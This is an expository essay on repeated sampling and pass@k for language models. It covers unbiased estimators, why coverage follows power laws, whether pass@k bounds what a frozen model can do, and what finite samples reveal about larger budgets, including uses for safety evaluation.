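# Repeated sampling and pass@k as a bound on what a fixed language model can do

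## Coverage, pass@k and what an upper bound would claim

Repeated sampling is a way to solve more problems with a language model without retraining it. The user gives the model the same problem many times and counts it as solved if any answer is right. Researchers call the share of problems solved coverage, or pass@k, and it rises with the number of answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one answer each and 70.2% with a hundred.

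The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, were the same for both of those figures. A model whose weights stay fixed is called frozen, though its prompt, sampling settings, tools and surrounding program may still change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the term test-time scaling for any method that improves a frozen model's results by using more computation on the question. Repeated sampling is about the simplest such method.

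Codex's score of 70.2% could be the most that anyone can get from the model with a hundred attempts per problem, or it could be the result of one rather crude method that better methods would beat. Whether pass@k is an upper or a lower bound depends on how some easily confused terms are defined, so the definitions come first.

A sample is one complete attempt at a problem. For a mathematics question, that means a worked solution with a final answer. For a software repair task, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts an entire session in which the model navigates a codebase and edits files as one sample. Two samples can therefore take vastly different amounts of compute.

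Samples from a language model differ because the software draws them at random. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a number called the temperature. At a low temperature, it nearly always draws the top-scoring token, so the samples look alike. At a higher temperature, the samples vary more and contain more mistakes. For one model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best single-sample results at a temperature of 0.2 and the best hundred-sample results at 0.8. A pass@k figure therefore depends on the prompt and the temperature as well as the model.

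A verifier checks whether a finished answer is correct. For formal mathematics, it can be a proof checker such as the one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For code, it is usually a set of tests. HumanEval, the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues measured Codex, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The definitions below assume that the verifier makes no mistakes, although real verifiers do.

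Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Pass@k is the expected coverage from k independent samples per problem.

### The formula for one problem

Write p for the single-attempt success rate, the probability that one sample solves a particular problem under a stated prompt and temperature. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If no sample sees the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

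pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the formula in the same way. It relies on the samples being independent, which they are because each is drawn from the same prompt with fresh randomness. The derivation therefore needs no assumptions about how the model reasons.

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems for which a single sample from the largest Codex model is correct with probability p = 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the chance of at least one correct solution is nearly 100% on the easiest problem, 84% on the middle one and about 5% on the hardest. A hundred samples raise the chance on the hardest to only 39%.

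The formula applies to each problem separately, and a benchmark score is the average of the results. For these three problems, that average is 63% at ten samples. A shortcut is to average the p values first, which gives about 0.36, and apply the formula once, but this yields 99%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the shortcut always gives too high a score unless every problem is equally hard, because extra samples on an easy problem cannot make up for failure on a hard one. They correctly call the shortcut curve an upper bound, but it limits only the coverage of repeated sampling, not what other ways of using the model can achieve.

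### Estimating pass@k from samples

Nobody knows p in practice. An experimenter draws N samples on a problem, with N at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced, now the standard one, is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take N = 10, c = 2 and k = 3. Ten samples contain C(10, 3) = 120 different trios. Eight of the samples are wrong, so C(8, 3) = 56 trios contain no correct answer. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Any trio out of ten independent samples is itself a set of three independent samples, so the calculation amounts to running the three-sample experiment 120 times on recycled data.

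An alternative is to substitute c/N = 0.2 for p in the formula, which gives 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. Chen and colleagues reject this plug-in estimate because it is too low on average. It amounts to drawing the three samples with replacement, so the same failure can count two or three times. If p really is 0.2, the plug-in is exactly right for this set of ten samples and their estimate of 0.53 is too high. But c varies from one set to the next, and over many sets their estimator averages 0.488, the true value, while the plug-in averages 0.451. The plug-in's shortfall also shrinks as N grows, so a laboratory that drew more samples would appear to have a better model.

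The experimenter averages the estimates over all the problems to get a figure for the whole benchmark. The estimator is undefined when k is greater than N, the number of samples per problem, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from this limit. With a hundred samples per problem, any figure for pass@1000 is an extrapolation.

Pass@k is easily confused with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Pass^k measures reliability, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives estimators for it. For the ten samples above, two of which succeeded, the estimate is 0.53 for pass@3 and zero for pass^3.

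### V(B), the best that any method can do

An inference method is any procedure that uses a frozen model to produce an answer. Let V(B) be the highest success rate that any method in a stated class M reaches within a budget B. The success rate on one problem is the probability that at least one submitted answer passes the verifier, and the success rate on a benchmark is the average of those probabilities.

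Two papers define quantities similar to V(B). *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) defines the best strategy for a single prompt as the settings of a method that maximise the chance of a correct answer at a given compute budget. *SETS* (2025), which combines sampling with self-checking and self-correction, applies the same idea to a whole dataset and caps the average compute per question. Both papers vary only the settings of a fixed method, whereas V(B) also lets the method vary, which makes it much harder to determine.

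Now suppose that M contains independent repeated sampling and that the budget allows k samples. Then V(k) is at least pass@k, because the best member of a set is at least as good as any particular member. That is the entire proof. It uses no facts about language models, and no experiment could overturn it. (Both sides do have to score success in the same way. A method that must hand in one answer, with no verifier to help it choose, may fall well short of pass@k.)

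Calling pass@k an upper bound means claiming that V(k) is no greater than pass@k. Since pass@k is also a lower bound, the two would then be equal, and no method in M would do better than repeated sampling. A single better method would refute this claim, but finding many worse ones would not prove it.

The strength of the claim depends on which methods M contains. If M contains only repeated sampling at one prompt and one temperature, pass@k is trivially a ceiling. If M contains every possible program, one of them prints the right answer without consulting the model, so V(B) is 100% at any budget and the ceiling claim is false. For the claim to be interesting, M must fall between these extremes, with a rule limiting what information a method may use and how it may query the model.

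A method can beat pass@k without making any single draw more accurate. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over ten candidate answers, one of them right. Ten independent samples find the right answer 65% of the time, since they often repeat candidates. Drawing the same ten candidates in random order without repeats finds it every time, though each draw, taken alone, still has a one in ten chance of being right. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that this gain of 0.349 over independent sampling is the largest possible with ten draws if each draw keeps its own success rate and only the dependence between draws changes. Under the same condition, the gain stays below 0.368 for any number of draws.

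Rearranging the attempts can gain almost nothing on hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.005, ten independent attempts solve the problem 4.9% of the time, and no rearrangement can exceed 5%. A method that greatly outperforms pass@k on a hard problem must therefore raise the success rate of the attempts themselves, which the theorem does not limit.

### Four meanings of "upper bound"

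Coverage is a real upper bound on the success rate of a system that must pick one answer from a fixed set of samples, and this probably lends some credibility to the other claimed limits. Brown and colleagues call it an upper bound because such a system cannot succeed if none of the samples is correct. Chen and colleagues give an example with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training. A hundred samples included a working program for 77.5% of problems, but picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. No selection rule could have solved more than 77.5% with those samples, but that limit does not apply to a different set of samples.

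The other three claims concern the model itself, and people often run them together.

Under a per-problem bound, no method in M solves a given problem with probability greater than 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the bound holds for every problem in a benchmark, it also holds for the average.

A bound on a benchmark average means that no method in M has a higher mean score than repeated sampling, but a method could still do better on individual problems. On the three Codex problems above, ten samples succeed with probabilities of about 100%, 84% and 5%, for an average of 63%. A method that scored 90%, 50% and 40% would average 60%, which is within the bound, yet it would be eight times as likely to solve the hardest problem. That difference may not matter much for ranking models, but it matters more than the average if the hardest problem is the one that worries you.

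A bound over all future methods is not limited to a stated class, so it covers procedures that nobody has invented yet. Experiments cannot establish such a bound because they can only compare existing methods. A theorem might, but it would need some description of what future methods are allowed to do, which would again limit the bound to a stated class. The bound is also informative only at a finite budget because, as Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible sequence a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples.

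Current work often treats a measured curve as a property of the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, describe coverage as "the primary metric to quantify the reasoning capacity of LLMs". They study whether reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, gives a model new abilities or only helps it find answers already within its reach more quickly. Pass@k is a sensible way to compare two models under the same procedure. But if the original model fails a problem k times, that shows only that repeated sampling did not reach the answer. Concluding that the original model could not have reached it by any method requires an upper bound on what the model can do on that problem.

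### Why the direction of the bound matters for limits on compute

Suppose a developer or a regulator wants to keep a model from doing something dangerous by limiting the computation that users may spend on each task. In tests, the model solves 2% of the dangerous tasks when given k samples per task, so they set the limit at the computation needed for k samples. If pass@k is an upper bound on what users can do within that limit, they can solve at most 2% of the tasks. But if it is only a lower bound, a user with a better method than repeated sampling may solve more of them with the same weights and the same amount of computation.

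Evidence on frontier models is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of spending the same total number of tokens: one long attempt, within which the model could submit many answers, or ten shorter independent attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ten short attempts raised the average success rate of six models from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems and deserves little weight by itself. Still, an evaluator who used only one of the two methods on both benchmarks would have set a limit on one of them that the other method can beat.

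McFadyen and colleagues therefore call their own results "a conservative lower bound". METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, also treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of the programs that researchers wrap around models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about what a model can do is "a claim about a testing configuration" if it doesn't explain how the testers got the model to perform. A limit on compute that starts from such a number needs either a margin for better methods or an argument that users won't have better methods.

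## Why coverage grows roughly as a power law in the number of samples

Most work on coverage curves starts from the experiments of Brown and colleagues. They wanted to know how far other models, on other tasks, keep improving with more samples as AlphaCode had. AlphaCode, an earlier system for competitive programming, kept improving up to a million samples per problem.

### Five tasks and up to 10,000 samples

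Two of the five tasks, GSM8K and MATH, are collections of mathematics word problems. GSM8K is at grade-school level, and MATH is harder. The experimenters picked 128 problems at random from each. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 MATH problems restated in Lean, so the model has to write a formal proof. CodeContests supplied 140 competitive programming problems. SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 issues from GitHub repositories. The model has to resolve each issue by editing the code until the repository's tests pass.

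On the first four tasks, two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, produced 10,000 independent samples per problem. SWE-bench sessions were too long for Llama 3, so Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money. On MATH and CodeContests, they also ran Google's Gemma models and eight models from Pythia, a research family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

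Coverage rose in nearly every case, often by a lot. The DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt score was 43%. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, tiny even for its time, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, though the graders checked only final answers and so counted lucky guesses. These models are long superseded, and their scores are no guide to current ones. The data are still useful because Brown and colleagues released every sample, marked as correct or incorrect, and later theorists used the results to test their explanations.

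Expected coverage is an average of the single-problem curves 1 − (1 − p)^k, each of which is smooth and never falls as k grows. Any model that solves at least one problem will therefore produce a smooth, rising curve. The experiments were informative because they showed the curve's specific shape, which this arithmetic does not determine.

### The logarithm of coverage follows the power law

A quantity y follows a power law in k if y = a·k^b for some constants a and b. Multiplying k by ten then always changes y by the same factor, and a plot of y against k with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line.

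Brown and colleagues found a relation of this kind for the logarithm of coverage. With c for coverage, their formula is

log(c) ≈ a·k^b, or equivalently c ≈ exp(a·k^b).

"Large Language Monkeys" models the logarithm of coverage as a power law in the number of samples k, log(coverage) ≈ ak^b, and calls this an exponentiated power law. The constant a is negative because the logarithm of a share below one is negative, and b is negative because that logarithm has to shrink towards zero as coverage approaches 100%. The paper did not derive the formula from theory but borrowed it from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which used a power law to relate the average log pass rate on coding problems to training compute.

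Schaeffer and colleagues later fitted the same formula to seven of the Pythia models on MATH, writing it as −log(c) ≈ a·k^(−b), with a and b positive. For Pythia-160M, a = 6.591 and b = 0.280, so the fitted coverage is exp(−6.591), or 0.14%, at one sample and 61% at 10,000. The measured values are 0.27% and 57%. This is a decent fit for a formula with two constants covering a 200-fold rise, though the fitted value at one sample is only about half the measured one.

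The power law applies to −log(c), where c is coverage, and not to the share of unsolved problems, 1 − c. The two are nearly equal when coverage is high. At 99% coverage, −log(c) is 0.01005 and the unsolved share is 0.01. The difference grows as coverage falls. At 57% they are 0.56 and 0.43, and at 0.27% they are 5.9 and just under 1.

The formula does not fit every curve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct visibly departs from it on MiniF2F-MATH, and Brown and colleagues concede that their laws are less exact than those relating a model's loss to its training compute. The Pythia models solved nothing on CodeContests, even with 10,000 tries each at every one of 140 problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. The formula cannot describe that result, because no choice of a and b gives a coverage of exactly zero. For the models it does describe, it assumes that coverage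 eventually reaches 100%, which no one has observed.

### Why the average falls so much more slowly than its parts

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that a power law is odd here, because the chance of failing a single problem k times is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. If p is 0.1, the problem remains unsolved with probability 35% after ten samples and 0.003% after a hundred. A power law falls far more slowly, so we need to explain how averaging exponential curves across problems can produce one.

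They first plotted the Pythia results problem by problem and reported that each curve falls exponentially, as the formula predicts. This check could hardly have failed, because the standard estimator they used gives a nearly exponential curve whatever the number of correct samples. A better reason to believe the curves are exponential is that the samples are independent.

Coverage grows roughly as a power law because the problems differ in difficulty. In an invented benchmark, half the problems have a single-attempt success rate of 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on. Each group is half the size of the one before and has a tenth of its success rate. The table gives the chance that a problem in each group is still unsolved.

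| Share of the benchmark | p | After 10 samples | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1/16 | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| the remaining 1/16 | 0.00001 or less | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% | 95% |
| **Whole benchmark** | | **65%** | **33%** | **16%** | **8%** |

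The unsolved share of each group falls exponentially once k passes 1/p. The groups reach this point one after another, so each tenfold increase in samples is enough to solve roughly one more group, which is half of the problems that were left. The unsolved share of the whole benchmark therefore halves each time k grows tenfold, which is a power law with b = 0.3.

### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues turn this picture into a pair of theorems. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across the benchmark, so that f(p)·dp is the share of problems whose success rate lies between p and p + dp. The unsolved share is the average of (1 − p)^k over all the problems:

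1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

Suppose the density behaves like C·p^(b−1) near p = 0, for some positive constants C and b. It can have any shape elsewhere. The result follows in three steps.

1. When k is large, only very small values of p contribute. A problem with p = 20/k stays unsolved with probability of about e^(−20), or two in a billion. The integral therefore depends only on the density near zero, where f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1).
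2. For such small p, (1 − p)^k is very nearly e^(−kp).
3. Substitute u = kp. The expression p^(b−1)·dp becomes k^(−b)·u^(b−1)·du, and the factor k^(−b) comes out of the integral.

What remains is

1 − pass@k ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is a constant for a given b, about 2.99 when b = 0.3. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same formula using the same substitution. Since the unsolved share and −log(c) are nearly equal when coverage is high, −log(c) follows the same power law at large k, with the same b.

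The other theorem is the converse. If −log(c) falls as A·k^(−b) for large k, then the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1). So only a density of this kind can produce a true power law, provided that the density is well behaved near zero. The published conditions are slightly too strict, because they require the density to be continuous down to p = 0. When b is below 1, as it is for all seven Pythia models, p^(b−1) goes to infinity there. We can avoid this problem by working with the share of problems whose success rate is below some threshold t. A classical theorem of Karamata then implies, without assuming continuity, that this share must shrink in proportion to t^b as t approaches zero.

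The benchmark in the table was built with b = 0.3, so lowering the threshold tenfold halves the share of problems below it.

Two worked cases show how much depends on b.

If **success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1**, the density is 1 everywhere, so C = 1 and b = 1. The integral then gives an unsolved share of exactly 1/(k + 1). To get the same result without calculus, we can simulate each attempt at a problem with success rate p by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a success if it falls below p. All k attempts fail exactly when p is smaller than all k numbers drawn. Since p is itself a random number between 0 and 1, it is the smallest of the k + 1 numbers with probability 1/(k + 1). The unsolved share is therefore a tenth after 9 samples and a hundredth after 99.

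With an exponent of b = 0.3, drawing ten times as many samples multiplies the unsolved share by 10^(−0.3), or 0.501. This roughly halves it, whereas on the evenly spread benchmark it would fall to a tenth. Bay and Yearick give the general rule that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples. At b = 0.3, the next halving therefore needs about nine new samples for every one already drawn. Cutting the unsolved share from 16% to 1% takes four halvings, or roughly 10,000 times as many samples.

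Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent b for the Pythia models in two ways, which allows a check of this account against real data. They fitted a straight line to the coverage curve on logarithmic scales, and they also fitted a smooth distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculated the exponent it implies. The two estimates agree closely on the mathematics problems. I would expect some agreement because both use the same samples, but it does show that the distribution and the curve are consistent with each other.

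The theorems concern success rates close to zero, but 10,000 samples cannot measure a success rate much below 1 in 10,000, so the shape of the density in that region comes from the fitted distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) states this objection precisely. It matters most for predicting coverage beyond the measured range.

### The S-shape of the whole curve

The theorems also apply only when k is large and most problems have been solved. Pythia-160M still had 43% of its problems unsolved at 10,000 samples, so the theorems do not explain why the formula fits the earlier part of its curve.

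*DecompRL* (2026) gives an argument that covers the full range of k. It measures a problem's difficulty by h, the logarithm of the number of samples the problem typically needs. On a logarithmic scale for k, each problem goes from almost certainly unsolved to almost certainly solved within a fairly narrow band around k = 1/p. If we treat that change as a sudden step, coverage at k samples is the share of problems with h below log(k). Coverage therefore rises slowly through the few easy problems, quickly through the bulk and slowly again through the hardest, which makes the curve S-shaped.

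The exponentiated power law corresponds to h following a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the hard side. Gumbel distributions often arise when one takes the largest of many random quantities, so *DecompRL* suggests that a problem may be difficult in several separate ways, with the worst of them setting its overall difficulty. A good fit to the curve is weak evidence for this interpretation.

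Brown and colleagues had already seen S-curves in their plots. Within a model family, the curves seemed to have the same slope and differ only in horizontal position. They shifted the curves sideways until all of them passed through a common point, after which they roughly coincided. If the match were exact, moving to a larger model would have the same effect on coverage as multiplying the number of samples by a constant, and raising coverage from 10% to 20% would take the same multiple of samples for every model in the family.

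The later fits support this only loosely. A sideways shift changes only a, but Schaeffer and colleagues find that b rises steadily with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. On their fitted curves, going from 10% to 20% coverage takes 6.3 times as many samples for Pythia-70M, 3.6 times for Pythia-160M and 2.6 times for Pythia-12B. Part of the difference may come from fitting an imperfect formula to different parts of the S-shaped curve, since the larger models start at higher coverage. Even so, "the same slope" only describes how the plots look and should not be used to predict one model's curve from another's.

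### When the power law fails

A power law requires ever harder problems, which a benchmark need not contain. Schaeffer and colleagues' simplest counterexample is a benchmark where every problem has the same success rate. The average across problems then follows the same curve as each problem, so the unsolved share falls exponentially with the number of samples. The fall is also roughly exponential if success rates vary but none is below some positive minimum.

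Some densities fall between these cases and a true power law. They extend down to p = 0 but shrink very fast as p approaches it. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if the density near zero is at most a constant multiple of exp(−c/p^α), for positive c and α, the unsolved share eventually falls faster than any power of k. With α = 1, it falls at least as fast as an exponential in the square root of k.

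Problems with a success rate of exactly zero make coverage level off below 100%, so only the remaining distance to that plateau can follow a power law. Bay and Yearick regard the plateau as a ceiling on the model's capability because they consider these problems beyond its reach. This goes too far, since a problem the model cannot solve under one prompt may be solvable, though hard, under another. Some zeros also come from errors in the benchmark. The only GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to "solve" in 10,000 samples has a wrong answer in the official key.

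The theorems also assume a continuous density, whereas real benchmarks have a limited number of problems. Among 128 problems one must be the hardest, and if its success rate is above zero, the unsolved share must eventually fall exponentially at the rate set by that problem. The power law can therefore hold only over a long middle range of sample counts. On a 128-problem version of the benchmark in the table, the groups shrink to a single problem at about p = 10^(−7), so the power law would last until some tens of millions of samples. Brown's team drew only 10,000, which is presumably why nobody has seen the power law end in their data.

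### Levi's alternative

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, offered two explanations for the same curves. One is a special case of the account above, in which each problem's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. It also multiplies coverage by a factor that allows for a plateau. Fitting it to the results of Brown's team gives an exponent of about 0.35.

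The other explanation assumes that attempts are correlated, instead of assuming that problems differ. Each new attempt then adds less than the one before, so k attempts are equivalent to only k_eff independent ones, where k_eff = 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ and κ measures how quickly the added value declines. At κ = 1, 10,000 attempts are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones, and the failure rate becomes a power law in k. By adjusting κ, Levi matches the language-model curves about as well at large k as with the beta distribution.

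Two different mechanisms can therefore produce much the same curve, and we cannot tell them apart from the fit alone. But repeated samples from a language model are drawn independently given the problem, so correlation between attempts cannot be the cause. Levi did find correlated errors in an experiment where a small image-generating network had to reproduce pictures from its training set. However, he computed the correlations across pictures of varying difficulty. A picture that is hard on one attempt is hard on the next, so independent attempts would have shown a similar pattern.

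### What the exponent describes

If b comes from the density of success rates near zero, it depends on the model, the problem set and the sampling settings.

The choice of problems has the largest effect. On the benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one problem in a thousand remains unsolved after 1,000 samples. Deleting the hardest 1% of the problems, those with p below 0.01, reduces that to about one in 23 million and removes the power law, even though the model and the sampling are unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help produce power laws by choosing problems with a wide spread of difficulty. They also suspect a selection effect, since a tidy power law is more likely to attract researchers' interest than a messy curve.

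The exponent b also depends on the model, as its rise across the Pythia family shows. It appears to be higher still for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Brown and colleagues report that this model solved 82.9% of their MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000, which implies an exponent of a little over 0.5. That figure is rough because the last value rests on two unsolved problems. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) also finds, in an exactly solvable linear model, that the exponent grows with the amount of training data until it reaches a limit set by the difficulty of the problems.

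In the Codex experiments, the best temperature depended on the number of samples. The coverage curves for lower and higher temperatures must therefore cross, so they cannot differ by a horizontal shift alone. Brown and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.6 on four of their tasks and 1.6 on SWE-bench Lite, which they chose as the best of four values tested on 50 issues. Differences in exponent across their tasks may therefore reflect the sampling settings as well as the tasks.

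A better inference method would also change the curve by changing the success rates. Suppose a new prompt made the model ten times as likely to solve each hard problem in a single attempt. With b = 0.3, the unsolved share at any large k would halve, as if the user had drawn ten times as many samples, and b would stay at 0.3. A method that helped the hardest problems most could raise b. The power law describes the success rates that the current method produces, so even a perfect fit is no evidence that another method could not do better with the same weights.

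## What a finite number of samples says about larger budgets

A coverage curve stops at the largest number of samples drawn, and it mostly does not limit what repeated sampling could achieve with a larger budget. The simplest example is a problem that the model has never solved.

### A thousand failures on one problem

Suppose a model gets a problem wrong in all of 1,000 independent samples. The standard estimator gives zero for every pass@k up to k = 1,000, but the single-attempt success rate p need not be zero. A run of 1,000 failures has probability (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when

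p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a model fails a problem in all 1,000 samples, we can say with 95% confidence that p, its chance of solving the problem in one sample, is at most about 0.003. If p were any larger, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n failures and no successes is close to 3/n. It assumes only that the samples are independent and that the verifier makes no mistakes.

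Putting this limit into the formula for pass@k gives a cap of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) after n failures. With n = 1,000, the cap is 3% for pass@10, 26% for pass@100, 95% for pass@1,000, and within a trillionth of 100% for pass@10,000. The problem could also be impossible for the model, so 1,000 failures are consistent with any pass@10,000 from 0 to nearly 100%.

Observing n straight failures generally puts a tight upper bound on pass@k only when k is far below n, and it provides little information about budgets well beyond n. To show that pass@k is under 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 straight failures for every attempt in the budget, or about 58,000 failures for a budget of 1,000.

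The 95% also applies only to a problem chosen in advance. If the evaluator tests 128 problems and wants the limit to hold for all of them at once, they replace 0.05 in the calculation with 0.05/128, which raises the limit on p after 1,000 failures from 0.003 to 0.008.

Failures on different problems can be combined if we only want to bound the average success rate. A Pythia model failed 10,000 times on each of the 140 CodeContests problems, so by the same argument its 140 success rates sum to at most 0.0003. Its expected coverage with another 10,000 samples per problem would then be at most 2%, but with a million samples per problem it could be as high as 88%.

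A flat stretch in a coverage curve is weak evidence about larger budgets for the same reason. If coverage stayed level from 1,024 to 13,312 samples per problem, few of the unsolved problems could have success rates above about 1 in 13,000, but any number of them could have a rate of 1 in a million.

### Two benchmarks that look identical

Singh and Singh prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n samples per problem generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, even with an unlimited supply of problems. If p is the model's success rate on a problem, the distribution of the number of correct answers depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across problems. Pass@k involves powers up to p^k, so when k is larger than n it depends on averages that the samples don't determine.

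Two invented benchmarks show the effect with n = 2. On benchmark A, 37.5% of the problems have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0.2. On benchmark B, 37.5% have p = 0 and the rest have p = 0.8. With two samples per problem, we should expect the same results from both: no correct answers on 40% of the problems, one on 20% and two on 40%. Pass@1 is 50% and pass@2 is 60% on both benchmarks, but pass@10 is 93% on A and 62.5% on B. With more samples, pass@k would approach 100% on A but stay at 62.5% on B.

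A and B are the extremes. Any benchmark with the same two-sample results has a pass@10 between 62.5% and 93%, and Singh and Singh show how to compute such ranges in general. A third sample per problem would distinguish A from B, but other pairs of benchmarks have the same three-sample results and differ only when more samples are drawn.

The theorem does not refute the scaling laws that researchers fit to coverage curves. Researchers can extrapolate if they assume a particular shape for the distribution of success rates, but the result then depends on that assumption for any information missing from the samples.

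### Forecasts from a small number of samples

Kazdan and colleagues use this approach in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They aim to predict pass@k for k up to 10,000 from between one and a hundred samples per problem. Safety is part of the motivation, because a model that nearly always refuses a harmful request may still comply once in many thousands of attempts. A developer with a huge number of users would want to know how often this happens before releasing the model.

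The usual method is to estimate pass@k at small k, plot the estimates on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, and these points have neither property. They are not independent because they are all computed from the same samples. For a single problem with at least one success and one failure, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k, so plotting more points adds no information about that problem.

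The share of problems left unsolved may not yet follow a power law at small k. Suppose that share is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term is larger at small k, and a straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.08% of problems remain unsolved at k = 10,000. The true figure is 4%, because the second term shrinks much more slowly and makes up nearly all of the sum by then.

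In tests by Kazdan's team, the regression often predicted success rates above 100%. This can happen because the team's version models coverage itself as a power law in k. The formula of Brown and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it models the logarithm of coverage as a power law and cannot exceed 100%.

Their own method assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). It then chooses the α and β that make the observed counts of correct answers most likely. Working from the counts avoids having to set p to zero for problems with no successes, since a small positive p would also explain that result. The forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

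They also change how samples are divided among problems. An easy problem will be solved at any large k, so measuring its success rate precisely wastes samples. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts. A theorem about a simpler estimator supports this approach. If the experimenter knew each problem's success rate p, the best number of samples for a problem would be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). The most useful problems for forecasting pass@1,000 are therefore those that the model solves about once in 2,000 tries. The practical rule, however, keeps assigning samples to impossible problems, which ideally should get none.

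The team tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They fitted each method to a small part of the records and compared its forecasts with the full set. They report that their method's forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and that for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. A tenfold drop in squared error is roughly a threefold drop in the typical error. An earlier beta-fitting method from Schaeffer and colleagues, extended to large k, consistently underestimated coverage.

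The most precise figures come from simulated data, with 64 problems, 256 samples in total and a forecast of pass@1,000. The mean squared error was 0.000006, a typical miss of about a quarter of a percentage point. It was 0.000017 when the samples were spread evenly over the problems, and 0.03 for the earlier method, a typical miss of 17 points. But the method's main assumption was true by construction, because the simulated success rates were uniform between 0 and 1, which is the beta distribution with α = β = 1.

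That assumption matters most near p = 0. Under a beta distribution, the unsolved share at large k shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), so α corresponds to the exponent b in the power law. But α is fitted to all the problems, including many with success rates of 10% or 50%. The forecast therefore depends on the density continuing smoothly from rates that the samples can measure to rates too low to measure. A beta distribution also rules out a group of problems with p exactly zero, although Kazdan and colleagues try a variant that allows one.

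With many problems and two samples on each, the best fit for both benchmark A and benchmark B is α = β = 1/3. This fit reproduces the two-sample results exactly and predicts a pass@10 of 77% on both, but the actual values are 93% on A and 62.5% on B.

A forecast is weaker than a bound. Whatever the success rates are, the rule of three fails at most one time in twenty, but the beta forecast has no such guarantee. Kazdan and colleagues prove that their prediction converges as the number of samples on a fixed set of problems grows, but they concede that the limit "need not equal" the true pass@k. Their data also stop at 10,000 attempts per problem, well short of the range that would matter to a company with millions of users. I would use the forecast to plan an experiment, but not to certify that a model is safe at an untested budget.

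### Unlimited samples and truncated sampling

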